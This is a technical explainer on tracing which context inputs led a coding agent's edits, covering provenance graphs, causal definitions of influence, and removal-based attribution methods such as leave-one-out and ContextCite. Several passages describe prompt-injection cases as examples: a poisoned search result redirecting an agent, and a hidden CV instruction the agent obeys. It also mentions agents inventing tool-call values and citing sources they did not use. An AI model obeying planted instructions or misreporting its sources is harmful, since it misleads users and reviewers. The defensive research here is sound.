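# Attributing a language-model agent's writes to the inputs in its context window

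## Why every input in the context could be behind a write

A coding agent is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, running inside a more conventional program called the harness. The model only produces text, and the harness acts on it by opening files, running commands and saving changes. In an afternoon, an agent may open several dozen documents and change a couple of dozen others. Anyone who later has to check, explain or reverse one of those changes will want to know which documents led to it. The session log lists every read and change in order but doesn't link each change to the reads behind it. Attribution is the attempt to supply those links, and the difficulty starts with how an agent runs.

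### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the working directory and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a request for a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again with the longer prompt. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

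To edit a file, the model calls the editing tool and puts the new text in the arguments, so it generates that text with the whole prompt as input.

In Codex, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so that the provider can reuse its earlier computation. A file the agent opened at the start is therefore still in the prompt, word for word, fifty calls later. The model also keeps nothing between calls, so whatever it has picked up during the session has to be in the prompt.

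A model's context window is the text it receives for one call. Engineers also use the term for the upper limit on that text, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes as a hard cap on input tokens (words and pieces of words). As a session nears the limit, Codex compacts the prompt, replacing it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the conversation. Some harnesses discard material much sooner. In the pipeline that *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines, the harness destroyed a third of all tool results while the window was 93% empty, choosing them by position regardless of their value.

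A log entry for opening a file does not prove that the file was still in the model's context at the time of the write. Attribution has to start from the exact prompt of the call that produced the write. Everything in that prompt could have influenced the write. Material no longer in the prompt could have influenced it only through something that remains there, such as a summary.

### An example session

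In a small example session, a user asks an agent to fix a client program that cannot connect to its server. The agent makes five tool calls, and on the sixth call the model requests an edit to `client.py`. By then the context holds six sources, where a source is any part of the context that an analyst treats as one unit.

| Order | Source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | "The client can't connect to the server. Please fix it." |
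| 2 | `AGENTS.md`, standing rules for agents | Read settings from constants; never type them inline |
| 3 | `config.py` | `PORT = 8443` |
| 4 | `README.md` | Set-up notes, which repeat that the server listens on port 8443 |
| 5 | `CHANGELOG.md` | Notes on past releases, none of them about connections |
| 6 | Test log | A refused connection at the line `connect(HOST, 8080)` in `client.py` |

The edit imports `PORT` from `config.py` and changes the failing line to `connect(HOST, PORT)`.

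A programmer reviewing the session would probably guess that the test log located the fault, that `config.py` supplied the name `PORT`, that `AGENTS.md` is the reason the line now holds a name instead of a number, and that the changelog had no influence. The README's role is harder to judge, because it repeats a number that the agent already had from `config.py`, and that number doesn't appear in the edit. The session log doesn't record any of these influences, only that six sources went in and one edit came out. The context also contains the model's own tool requests and any remarks it wrote along the way, mixed in with the files.

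### Provenance graphs and the missing rule

Provenance is the history of how a thing came to be, and programmers usually store it as a graph. The standard vocabulary is *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards. *PROV-DM* defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. Since files change, each version of a file counts as a separate entity. An activity, such as a run of a program, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. A `used` edge links an activity to an entity it drew on, and a `wasGeneratedBy` edge links an entity to the activity that produced it.

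The `wasDerivedFrom` edge joins two entities directly. The standard defines a derivation as transforming one entity into another, updating an entity to produce a new one, or constructing a new entity "based on a pre-existing entity".

Treat the sixth model call, together with the edit it orders, as one activity. The harness can then write these lines:

```
used(call6, request)
used(call6, AGENTS.md)
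used(call6, config.py)
used(call6, README.md)
used(call6, CHANGELOG.md)
used(call6, test-log)
wasGeneratedBy(client.py-v2, call6)
```

None of these lines requires judgement, because the harness built the prompt and ran the edit. The old version of `client.py` also belongs in the graph, and its link doesn't have to be estimated because the editing tool reads that version itself. The open question is which `wasDerivedFrom` lines belong below these.

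A call that used the README and generated the new `client.py` did not necessarily derive the new `client.py` from the README. Moreau and Missier write that a chain of usage and generation is necessary for a derivation, but "it is not sufficient", because some influence has to occur as well. For example, an artist may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas, and nobody would normally call the painting a derivation from that paint. The standard does not define that influence, and it leaves the finding of derivations to "unspecified means".

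*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013), a companion specification, turns the point into formal rules. If a record states that entity *e2* derives from *e1* and names the activity *a*, the generation and the usage involved, a program may infer that *a* used *e1* and generated *e2*. No rule lets a program infer the derivation from the usage and generation. The omission looks deliberate, since the specification gives the inference in both directions for communication between two activities. It also states that no inference makes `wasDerivedFrom` transitive, so if *e3* derives from *e2* and *e2* from *e1*, a program cannot infer that *e3* derives from *e1*.

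An agent's harness can easily record usage and generation, but those records don't establish which inputs a write depended on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, makes the same distinction based on where each edge comes from. The harness emits the usage and generation edges, and anyone can reproduce them from the log. Dependence edges must be inferred by replaying the run, removing an input or tracking the flow of information. The agent can also name its own sources, but the survey ranks such edges as the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item that it never mentions.

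### Dependency explosion

A recorder could still link each output to every input that came before it. Security researchers have seen the result in operating systems, where an audit log lists system calls, the requests that programs make to read a file, open a connection or start another program. An investigator who finds malicious software follows the graph built from this log back to the point of entry and forward to the damage. If each running program is a single node, the graph links everything the program writes to everything it had read by then. A browser or mail server may run for weeks, so one write can be linked to weeks of input.

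Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, call the result dependence explosion. In their example, a user keeps a mail reader and the Firefox browser open, and within 29 minutes visits 11 websites and reads 14 emails, one of which carries a link that plants a trojan. The audit graph contains 225 network connections, any of which could be the source of the trojan. Timing does not help identify the source, because the connection closest to when Firefox saved the trojan was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the saving of the file.

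Lee and colleagues' remedy, a system named BEEP, uses the fact that long-running programs run in a loop that handles one request, message or click per pass. All 94 Linux applications they examined had this structure. BEEP logs where each pass begins and ends, gives each pass its own node in the graph, and tracks the memory accesses that carry data from one pass to another. In the trojan case, this shrank the graph from 354 edges to 23. Across three case studies, the graphs were about 41 times smaller than those from standard auditing, and the programs ran less than 1.4% slower.

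Giving each model call in an agent's loop its own node helps very little, because each pass takes in the input of every pass before it, whereas a pass of a browser's loop handles only its own request. The sixth call of the example session already has its own node, and it used all six sources.

### Inside one model call

To trace a write more precisely, an analyst would have to look inside the call. This is possible with conventional software, where BEEP finds and logs the instructions that move data between passes. But as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Sightline*, "no code describes what happens inside an LLM [large language model] call". The code that runs a model does the same arithmetic whatever the prompt, and what the model does with a particular file depends on billions of learned numbers. Attention, the operation that moves information from one position in the text to another,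 also gives at least a little weight to every input, so an analyst can't drop the link between an input and a write on the grounds that the input's weight is zero.

Program analysis has therefore relied on two crude approaches. Conservative merge treats every output as dependent on everything in the context. It misses no influence, but it records many spurious edges, which are links from inputs that did not influence the write. Truncation treats the output as dependent on nothing, so every true influence becomes a missed edge. Security tools mostly use conservative merge. They attach labels such as "untrusted" or "secret" to data and must decide which labels a model's output inherits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, says that for now the only safe assumption is that the output inherits all of them. The paper calls the result label explosion, in which every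 piece of data soon carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Xu and colleagues studied model calls in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. Conservative merge would be a tolerable approximation for agents if their share of such inputs were that small, but it is probably a good deal larger and likely to grow as the session goes on. The prompts in the study are templates, with slots that a programmer made for material the task was meant to need, whereas an agent's context collects whatever the agent opened while looking around, including changelogs.

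The number of candidate edges from inputs to writes grows quickly. Suppose an agent makes 40 reads and then 25 writes. Every write has all 40 reads in its context, which gives 40 × 25 = 1,000 candidate edges. If each write depended on three of the reads, 75 of those edges would be true and the other 925 (92.5%) would be spurious. Earlier writes are also in the context, and they add another 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 candidate edges.

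Putting all 40 reads before all 25 writes is a simplification. Agents mix the two, and in *IDE-Bench* (2026) the models went back to reading after 55.9% of edits. With reads and writes spread evenly over the session, the count falls to about 500. The proportions are ordinary enough, since the read-to-edit ratios in that benchmark ran from 1.70 to 5.29, against 1.6 here. Real use is more write-heavy. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with 294,394 calls to read a file and 325,519 to edit or write one. The average session therefore has about 16 reads and 18 changes, or up to 300 candidate edges, before counting searches and shell commands that also print file contents. A 1,000-edge session is long, but not extraordinary.

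### What a finer record is for

One use of attribution is undoing damage. Suppose the README in the example turns out to be out of date, or an attacker has tampered with it. Someone then has to find every write that relied on it. A merged record returns every write made after the agent opened the file, and reverting them all throws away good work. Deleting only the README leaves the damage in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the field. In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an agent that acted on a bad record has "no bounded set of decisions to repair".

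*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a usable record of dependencies can help repair errors caused by false items in an agent's memory, which persists across sessions. The method follows recorded dependencies forward from a false item, keeps any affected step that also has independent support, switches off the unsupported memories and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs. It ignores links that record only the order of steps, because coming after a false item is no evidence that a step was affected by it. On 150 test cases it restored a correct answer in 85.3%, against 77.3% for the strongest competing method, in which a language model judges what to repair, and it used 41.8% fewer model calls. But recomputing less also let the original failure return more often, in 26.6% of cases against 12.1% for the competing method.

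The method also relies on agents reporting, at each step, which memories and observations each claim rests on, and that information is missing here. Inferring edges that the agent did not record is outside its scope. According to the paper, missing edges let contamination go untraced, and spurious ones invalidate sound work.

The other use is explaining a single edit. A reviewer who sees `connect(HOST, PORT)` and wants to know why the line no longer holds a plain number needs one edge to `AGENTS.md`, one to `config.py`, and perhaps one to the test log to show what prompted the change. Spurious edges do more harm here than in a clean-up, where they only cause some repeated work, because six equally weighted links don't explain the edit. The same backward trace can also expose an edit with no basis in the context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026)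 builds a check on this idea, since a value that an agent makes up for a tool call has no valid path back to the context. A merged record cannot support this check, because conservative merge would link the edit to all six sources even if the agent had typed in port 9443, which appears in none of them, just as it does for the correct edit.

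## What it means for an input to have influenced a write

PROV makes influence a condition of derivation but doesn't define influence, so anyone who adds a `wasDerivedFrom` line has to choose a test for it. Researchers have proposed several. They all give the same result for the changelog, which influenced nothing, but their results differ for the README and, in some cases, for `AGENTS.md`.

### Causing an edit and supporting it

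*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution" in work on language models. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement, as a citation does. Contributive attribution looks for the sources that caused the model to produce it. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) applies the idea to the context window, scoring each source by how much it led the model to produce a given piece of output, and calls this task context attribution.

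An input can influence a write without supporting it, as when an agent misreads a file. Suppose the README said that `PORT` was in `settings.py` until version 2, and the agent overlooked "until version 2" and wrote `from settings import PORT`. A search for sources that support this broken import would find none, but a contributive method should identify the README as its cause, and a programmer fixing the import needs to see that file.

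An input can also support a write without influencing it. If the edit had contained the number 8443, the README would have supported it whether or not the model used the README. The model might not have needed either file, since 8443 is a common port for secure web servers. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that a source can get a low score when it states a fact the model already knows. Its score then looks the same as an irrelevant source's.

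People most often confuse the two kinds of attribution when they interpret citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document is in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write that and then cite whichever document agrees. They call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations.

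Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. Then they copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker both times, but its citation changed from an article about him to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set of web questions. No citations moved when nothing was planted. These rates can't be compared directly with the 57% figure, which came from a much larger model and a test without such a control. Even the lower rates mean that an agent's own list of the files it used may name files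 that support what it wrote rather than files that influenced it.

### Copied content and control influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a tool result can affect a later tool call. In explicit content propagation, part of the result appears in the call's arguments, copied or reworded. In implicit control influence, none of the result appears there, but replacing it with neutral content would change whether the agent makes the call or what arguments it passes.

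In the example session, `config.py` supplied copied content, the name `PORT`. `AGENTS.md` had control influence. No words of its rule appear in the edit, but without the rule the agent might well have typed 8443. The user's request also had control influence, since there would have been no edit without it. The test log had both kinds of influence. It prompted the edit and identified the faulty line, and the model copied `connect(HOST,` from it into the new line, since the agent never opened `client.py`.

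Such double roles are common. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples of control influence, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its findings to a web address. The address then appears in the call's arguments, so the result influenced both the decision to make the call and its content. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 8,119 pairs, each consisting of a value that a program had inserted into a prompt and the model's output. They sorted the pairs with 25 labels, and more than one label applied to 76.3% of them. Their scale runs from exact copying through rewording and summary to a single extracted signal, and finally to no trace. A product review that the model turns into the score "4" sits near the bottom, since the review determines the digit but need not contain it.

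A tool that compares strings will find the copied name but miss the rule, so its record would lack the edge to `AGENTS.md`.

### Reach and local sensitivity

In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues cover both kinds of influence with one yes-or-no property called reach. Their sources are the slots in prompt templates, which they call placeholders. A placeholder reaches the output if the output "visibly reflects" its content, either because the output copies or transforms the content or because the content determines a decision, a selection, a computed value, the format, or a quantity such as the length. A placeholder does not reach the output if the output shows no observable use of it, for example because the model ignored it or refused the request. Reach applies to one recorded call, so the same file may reach one write and not the next.

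If each file counts as a placeholder, `config.py`, the test log and the request all reach the edit, as does `AGENTS.md`, because it determined the form of the argument. The changelog does not. On a plain reading the README doesn't either, since the edit contains nothing from it. But if the model concluded from the README that the port in `config.py` was right, and so that importing `PORT` would fix the fault, then the README helped to determine a decision, even though the edit would look the same either way.

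Local sensitivity is a different property, how much the output responds to a tiny change in the source. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating it that uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first turns tokens into. The method is based on the idea of adding a small random disturbance *U* to the embeddings of one stretch of the prompt while everything else stays fixed. The flow from that stretch to the next token *Y* is defined as the mutual information I(*U*; *Y*), the number of bits that seeing the token would reveal about the disturbance. If the disturbance never affects the token, the flow is zero. Exact calculation is impractical for large models, so the method uses an approximation that does not understate the flow when the disturbance is small enough. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV hides an instruction to recommend the candidate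 at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

Štorek and colleagues state that they do not ask how the model behaves under arbitrary changes to the prompt. That restriction matters when a model is confident, as Xu and colleagues show with a toy model that chooses between two tokens. The first token has a score of 20*u* and the other a score of 0, where *u* stands for the content of the source and is 1 in the recorded call. The model then picks the first token with a probability about two billionths short of 1. The gradient, which measures the effect of a slight change to *u*, is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But setting *u* to −1 makes the model pick the other token, so the source decides the output even though small changes to it have almost no effect.

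In the example, the next word may be almost certain by the time the model has written `from config import`, and slightly disturbing the embeddings of `config.py` would then have little effect. But renaming the constant to `SERVER_PORT` would still change the edit. An edge to `config.py` is correct however sure the model was, so reach suits a provenance record better.

### Necessary sources and sufficient sets

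Neither definition specifies what "determines" means. The usual starting point is the but-for test of necessity, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The test is widely used in law and is described in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024). The request passes it as a cause of the whole edit. `AGENTS.md` passes it as a cause of the edit using a name instead of a number, provided that the model would have typed the number without the rule.

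The test needs a standard for when two outputs count as the same. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" for the diameter of the moon. A source contributed if the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim. For code, a sensible standard would ignore the position of the import line but treat `PORT` and `8443` as different. Most models also choose their words with some randomness, so an edit can change from one run to the next even with every source in place. The test therefore has to compare probabilities.

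The opposite test is whether a source would have been sufficient to produce the write. No single file in the session passes. Given only `config.py` and no request, for example, the agent has nothing to fix. The request, the test log, `config.py` and `AGENTS.md` together are probably sufficient, but so are those four plus the changelog, so belonging to a sufficient set proves little. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) builds on the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that the set would not be sufficient without it. This rules out the changelog. Under this definition, a source can also count as a cause when the but-for test misses it because another source carries the same fact, a problem covered in a later section.

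But crediting every such source can mean crediting one the model didn't use. If the README and `config.py` could each have supplied a number and the model took it from `config.py`, the README was only a possible source. Philosophers call this preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as the case in which two routes might each have produced the outcome and only one operated. Formal definitions of causation still differ on how to handle such cases, and Beckers alone derives twelve definitions before recommending one.

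*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) distinguishes the prospective question of whether one thing could cause changes in another from the retrospective question of whether it was the actual cause in a given scenario. A derivation edge is a retrospective claim, so an edge to this `AGENTS.md` needs evidence about this edit, even if rule files shape most agents' code.

### One edit, several decisions

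Whether a source was necessary also depends on which part of the edit we consider. The short edit to `client.py` contains at least four decisions.

| Decision | Where it shows | Likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to change anything | The tool call as a whole | User's request, test log |
| Which file and line | The file path and the replaced line | Test log |
| Which setting to use | `PORT` and its import | `config.py` |
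| A name or a number | `PORT` where `8443` would also work | `AGENTS.md` |

An edge that links the new `client.py` to `AGENTS.md` without further detail suggests that the rule shaped the whole change, when it had no part in choosing the file. An edge therefore needs a target span, the stretch of output that it explains. Worledge and colleagues include a start and an end position in the output in the unit they attribute, because clauses of one sentence may have different sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use spans when they attribute output to context. To attribute tokens *i* to *j* of a response, they use the probability of those tokens given the context, the query and every earlier token of the response, so the score covers only what the sources add at that point.

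One span can involve more than one decision. The last two rows of the table both concern the word `PORT`, but they compare it with different alternatives. The model wrote `PORT` rather than 8080 because of the test log and `config.py`, and rather than 8443 because of `AGENTS.md`. A harness can store a span as two numbers, but it would need another field or a note to record the alternative.

### Where the reference answers come from

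To measure an attribution method's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the true sources. The strongest evidence comes from planting a value that exists nowhere else. Xu and colleagues wrote 150 prompts for each of four models, with a unique name, word, number or web address in one placeholder. An output that repeats the value exactly must have taken it from the placeholder, and 476 of the 600 outputs did repeat it. The value may or may not have influenced the other 124, because a model can use a value without repeating it.

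The planted value has to be unique. When Khan and Bhuyan chose four ordinary words from a model's answer, the same words appeared in 60–74% of repeat answers with nothing planted.

Planting would only partly work in the example session. Changing 8443 in `config.py` to an unusual number would prove nothing, because the edit never states the number. Giving the constant an unusual name would work. No planted value can test the rule in `AGENTS.md`, because the rule affects the edit without any of its words appearing there. The value also has to be in place before the run, so planting can produce test cases but can't determine what happened in a past session.

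For ordinary calls, Xu and colleagues used three language models from different developers (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) as judges. Each read the full prompt, the placeholder in question and the recorded output, and applied fixed rules to decide whether the placeholder reached the output. In up to three further rounds, each judge was shown the other two's verdicts and reasons and could change its own verdict. The final label was the one at least two judges supported. As a check, two human authors independently labelled 200 randomly chosen pairs.

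Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.76 among the three models before discussion and 0.74 among all five labellers on the 200 pairs. Those are respectable figures, but "does not reach" was by far the rarer answer. If it makes up 13% of verdicts, the middle of the range given earlier, a kappa of 0.76 implies that a second judge will agree with such a verdict about 79% of the time (0.13 + 0.76 × 0.87). Roughly one in five of the verdicts that would justify leaving an edge out would therefore be in dispute before discussion.

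Agreement also doesn't establish cause. The judges read a transcript and never rerun the model, so their labels show only whether the output looks as if it used the source. Such labels are a sound basis for detecting copied text and obvious decisions, and for ranking methods, but a weaker one for detecting control influence. Xu, Cheng and colleagues, who developed the labelling procedure, report that their judges marked a system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) as ignored although it had shaped the style of the output. Judges could make the same mistake with `AGENTS.md`.

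Cai and colleagues avoid judges by setting the label when they design each scenario. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, and in half of the scenarios, content from an untrusted source is meant to reach or influence a sensitive action. This covers control influence, which planted values cannot, but the label describes the scenario's design rather than a particular run. An agent that disregarded the source would still count as influenced.

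None of these procedures would establish whether the README influenced the edit in the example session. The README contains no planted value, nobody designed the session as a test, and a judge who finds no trace of the README in the edit would probably conclude that it had no influence. To learn more, an analyst has to run the model again with the README altered or removed.

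## Removing inputs and measuring the change

A model's edits can vary by chance from run to run, so removal methods keep the edit the model originally made. A program gives the model the altered context followed by the recorded edit and reads the probability the model assigns to each recorded token, a technique called teacher forcing. If removing a file makes the edit much less likely, the file helped produce it. Each run takes one forward pass through the model and generates no new text.

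### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one source at a time and keeps everything else. With *W* for the recorded write and *C* for the full context, the score of a source *s*, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel define it in *AttriBoT* (2024), is:

score(*s*) = log *p*(*W* | *C*) − log *p*(*W* | *C* without *s*)

The probability of a write is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. An analyst can score a single span of the write by adding up only that span's terms. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A score of 0.7 nats means the source roughly doubled the probability, and 2.3 nats means it multiplied the probability by ten.

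This example leaves the README out of the session because it repeats the port number, which would complicate the test. Suppose the model gives the name `PORT` in the import line a probability of 0.90 with `config.py` in the context and 0.05 without it. The score of `config.py` is ln 0.90 − ln 0.05 ≈ 2.9 nats, so the file made the name 18 times as likely. Removing the changelog might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.89, which gives the changelog a score of about 0.01.

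The measured effect depends on which span is scored. `PORT` occurs twice in the edit. If the import line comes first, removing `config.py` would barely affect the second `PORT`, in `connect(HOST, PORT)`, because the model can copy the name from its own import. The span to score is the first place where the edit could have gone differently.

For `AGENTS.md` that place is earlier still, at the start of the import line, because a model that starts importing a constant has already chosen not to type the number. Suppose the rule raises the probability of starting that line from 0.60 to 0.95. Its score is then only 0.46 nats, because the model often uses named constants without the rule. Xu and colleagues prove that if the model gives a recorded token a probability of at least *m* both with and without the source, removing the source changes the token's log-probability by at most (1 − *m*)/*m*.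 When *m* is 0.9, that limit is 0.11 nats, however closely the model followed the rule.

For a long span, both averaging and summing the drop over tokens can give a misleading score. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, which a later section covers, applies leave-one-out to the steps of whole agent sessions and divides the drop by the number of tokens. If only one token in a 40-token edit depends on `config.py`, its 2.9-nat drop averages only 0.07 nats per token. With summing, 40 tokens that each lose 0.05 nats total 2.0 nats, even though none of them depended much on the source.

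A program can remove a source by deleting its tokens, replacing them with a neutral placeholder, or leaving them in place and blocking the model from attending to them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention blocking to train a predictor of removal effects. That predictor belongs with the methods that examine the model's internals.

### Random removals and a linear fit

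Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for every source, plus one for the full context. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in September 2024, removes many sources at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered. It has four steps:

1. Flip a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it. The result is a random mask.
2. Rebuild the prompt from the kept sources and use teacher forcing to get the probability *p* of the recorded output.
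3. Convert *p* to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, whereas a logit can be any number, which makes it a better target for a linear formula.
4. After enough runs, fit the formula logit = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *vᵢ* is 1 if the run kept source *i* and 0 if it did not. The weights *wᵢ* are the scores.

The fit uses lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero.

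Four invented runs on the example session show the idea. The user's request stays in every prompt, and the output is the first `PORT`.

| Run | `AGENTS.md` | `config.py` | Changelog | Test log | *p* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | kept | removed | kept | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| 2 | removed | kept | kept | removed | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| 3 | kept | removed | kept | kept | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| 4 | removed | removed | removed | kept | 0.06 | −2.8 |

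The logit is high in the two runs that kept `config.py` and low in the two that removed it. A weight of about 5 on `config.py` and zero on everything else fits all four runs well.

The ContextCite weight of 5 is consistent with the 2.9 nats from leave-one-out. The weight is a difference in logits and the leave-one-out score is a difference in log-probabilities, so a cut-off that suits one method will not suit the other. Leave-one-out measures what a source adds when everything else is present, while a ContextCite weight is closer to an average of what it adds across many contexts with about half the sources removed.

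### Why 32 runs can cover 98 sentences

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite scores all 98 after 32 runs. An ordinary regression would have 99 unknowns, the 98 weights and the constant *b*, which 32 measurements could not determine. Lasso can estimate them here because nearly all the weights are zero. Two sentences account for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

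If 98 sentences are each randomly kept or removed in each of 32 runs, and a single sentence decides the answer, the probability of the answer falls in exactly the runs where that sentence is missing. Among the other 97 sentences, the one with the closest pattern of presence and absence would typically agree in only about 23 of the 32 runs, which helps identify the deciding sentence.

A known result in statistics is that finding *k* deciding sources among *d* takes on the order of *k* log *d* runs. The total number of sources therefore has little effect. Going from 98 sentences to 196 raises log *d* only from 4.6 to 5.3, while going from two deciding sentences to four doubles the number of runs.

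To test the assumption that few sources matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. For news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, the count was usually small. The assumption holds less well for smaller sources. With single words as sources, the scores predicted removal effects less accurately, perhaps because a statement can depend on many words and neighbouring words depend on one another. A provenance record that links writes to whole files should therefore be more reliable than one that links them to individual lines.

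One set of runs is enough to analyze several decisions in the same edit. Each run gives a probability for every token of the write, so the analyst can use the same 32 runs to fit one formula to the file path, another to the start of the import line and a third to `PORT`.

### How well the scores predict removal

One of the two measures Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to judge attribution scores is the top-*k* log-probability drop. They remove the *k* highest-scoring sources together and record how far the log-probability of the output falls. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. When *k* is 1, leave-one-out gets the best possible result by construction.

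The linear datamodeling score also covers the remaining sources. The tester draws a new set of random masks and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sources that the mask keeps to predict how likely the output will be. The tester then ranks the masks by this prediction and by the probability the model actually gives, and computes the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. An analyst can run the same check on a single write by holding a few runs back from the fit. If the correlation is low, the linear formula describes that write badly and its scores are not reliable enough to store.

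The main tests used Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a whole Wikipedia article, questions that need facts from several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on the top-*k* drop, including leave-one-out and similarity in meaning between source and output. It also had a high linear datamodeling score on every dataset. Using 256 runs improved the results further. Average attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

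There are better ways to use 32 runs than testing 32 random masks. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a method that chooses each removal based on earlier results, and compares it with ContextCite using the same number of model calls. In one test, removing three sources lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.99 when they were the ones the new method ranked highest, 0.72 when they were ContextCite's top three, and 0.27 when they were picked at random.

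ContextCite can also find planted instructions, such as those an attacker might add to a README. One attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of those 91. On twenty handwritten attacks against Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted sentence first 90% of the time. It failed to do so when the attack changed only a detail of the answer. For example, a sentence hidden in an article about a pool player told the model to mention a different form of the game, and the model complied in an answer that otherwise followed the article. The planted sentence still scored among the top three. Scoring only the altered words instead of the whole answer would probably have helped.

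Both measures use the effect of removal as the ground truth for influence. A method can do perfectly on them and still miss an influence that removal doesn't expose, so they can't establish whether a method's score justifies a derivation edge.

### What a long session costs

The texts in these tests were short. A context may hold 200,000 tokens by the time the agent makes a late write, and running the model over it 64 times processes 12.8 million tokens for that one write, before any caching. Random masks reduce this to about 6.4 million, because each run leaves out roughly half the context.

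Attributing every write in a session takes much more computation. If the context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens and the agent makes 25 writes along the way, the average write has 100,000 tokens before it, and 64 full-length runs for each write would process 160 million tokens in total. The session itself processes each of its 200,000 tokens about once if the model can reuse earlier computation, so attribution would process about 800 times as many tokens as the session. The runs don't depend on one another, so a provider could finish quickly by doing them in parallel, but the total computation would be the same.

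Leave-one-out also scales worse than ContextCite. With *d* sources of *T* tokens each, it processes *T* × *d* × (*d* − 1) tokens, so a session twice as long takes about four times as much compute. ContextCite's compute roughly doubles, because the runs get longer but their number barely changes. Leave-one-out seems practical for the six files in the example session but not for every line of a long session.

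### Making removal cheaper

Liu and colleagues use three methods to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out, and test them mainly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the model being explained.

Caching is the first way to reduce the computation. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing the fifth of six files leaves the results for the first four unchanged, so the program can store and reuse them. Averaged over all the sources, this avoids half the work in theory, and in practice the program ran 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. Caching barely speeds up random masks, because half of them remove the first source, and on average only one kept source comes before the first gap.

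A coarse-to-fine search first scores whole paragraphs, keeps the best few, and then scores their sentences in a shortened context containing only those paragraphs. This assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. On questions about several documents, the correlation between the two was 0.97. An agent session can be searched the same way, first by tool result and then by line. Suppose a session holds 40 tool results of 50 lines and 5,000 tokens each. Removing each of the 2,000 lines in turn from the full context would require processing 400 million tokens. Removing each tool result in turn, and then each line of the best three in a context containing only those three, requires about 10 million.

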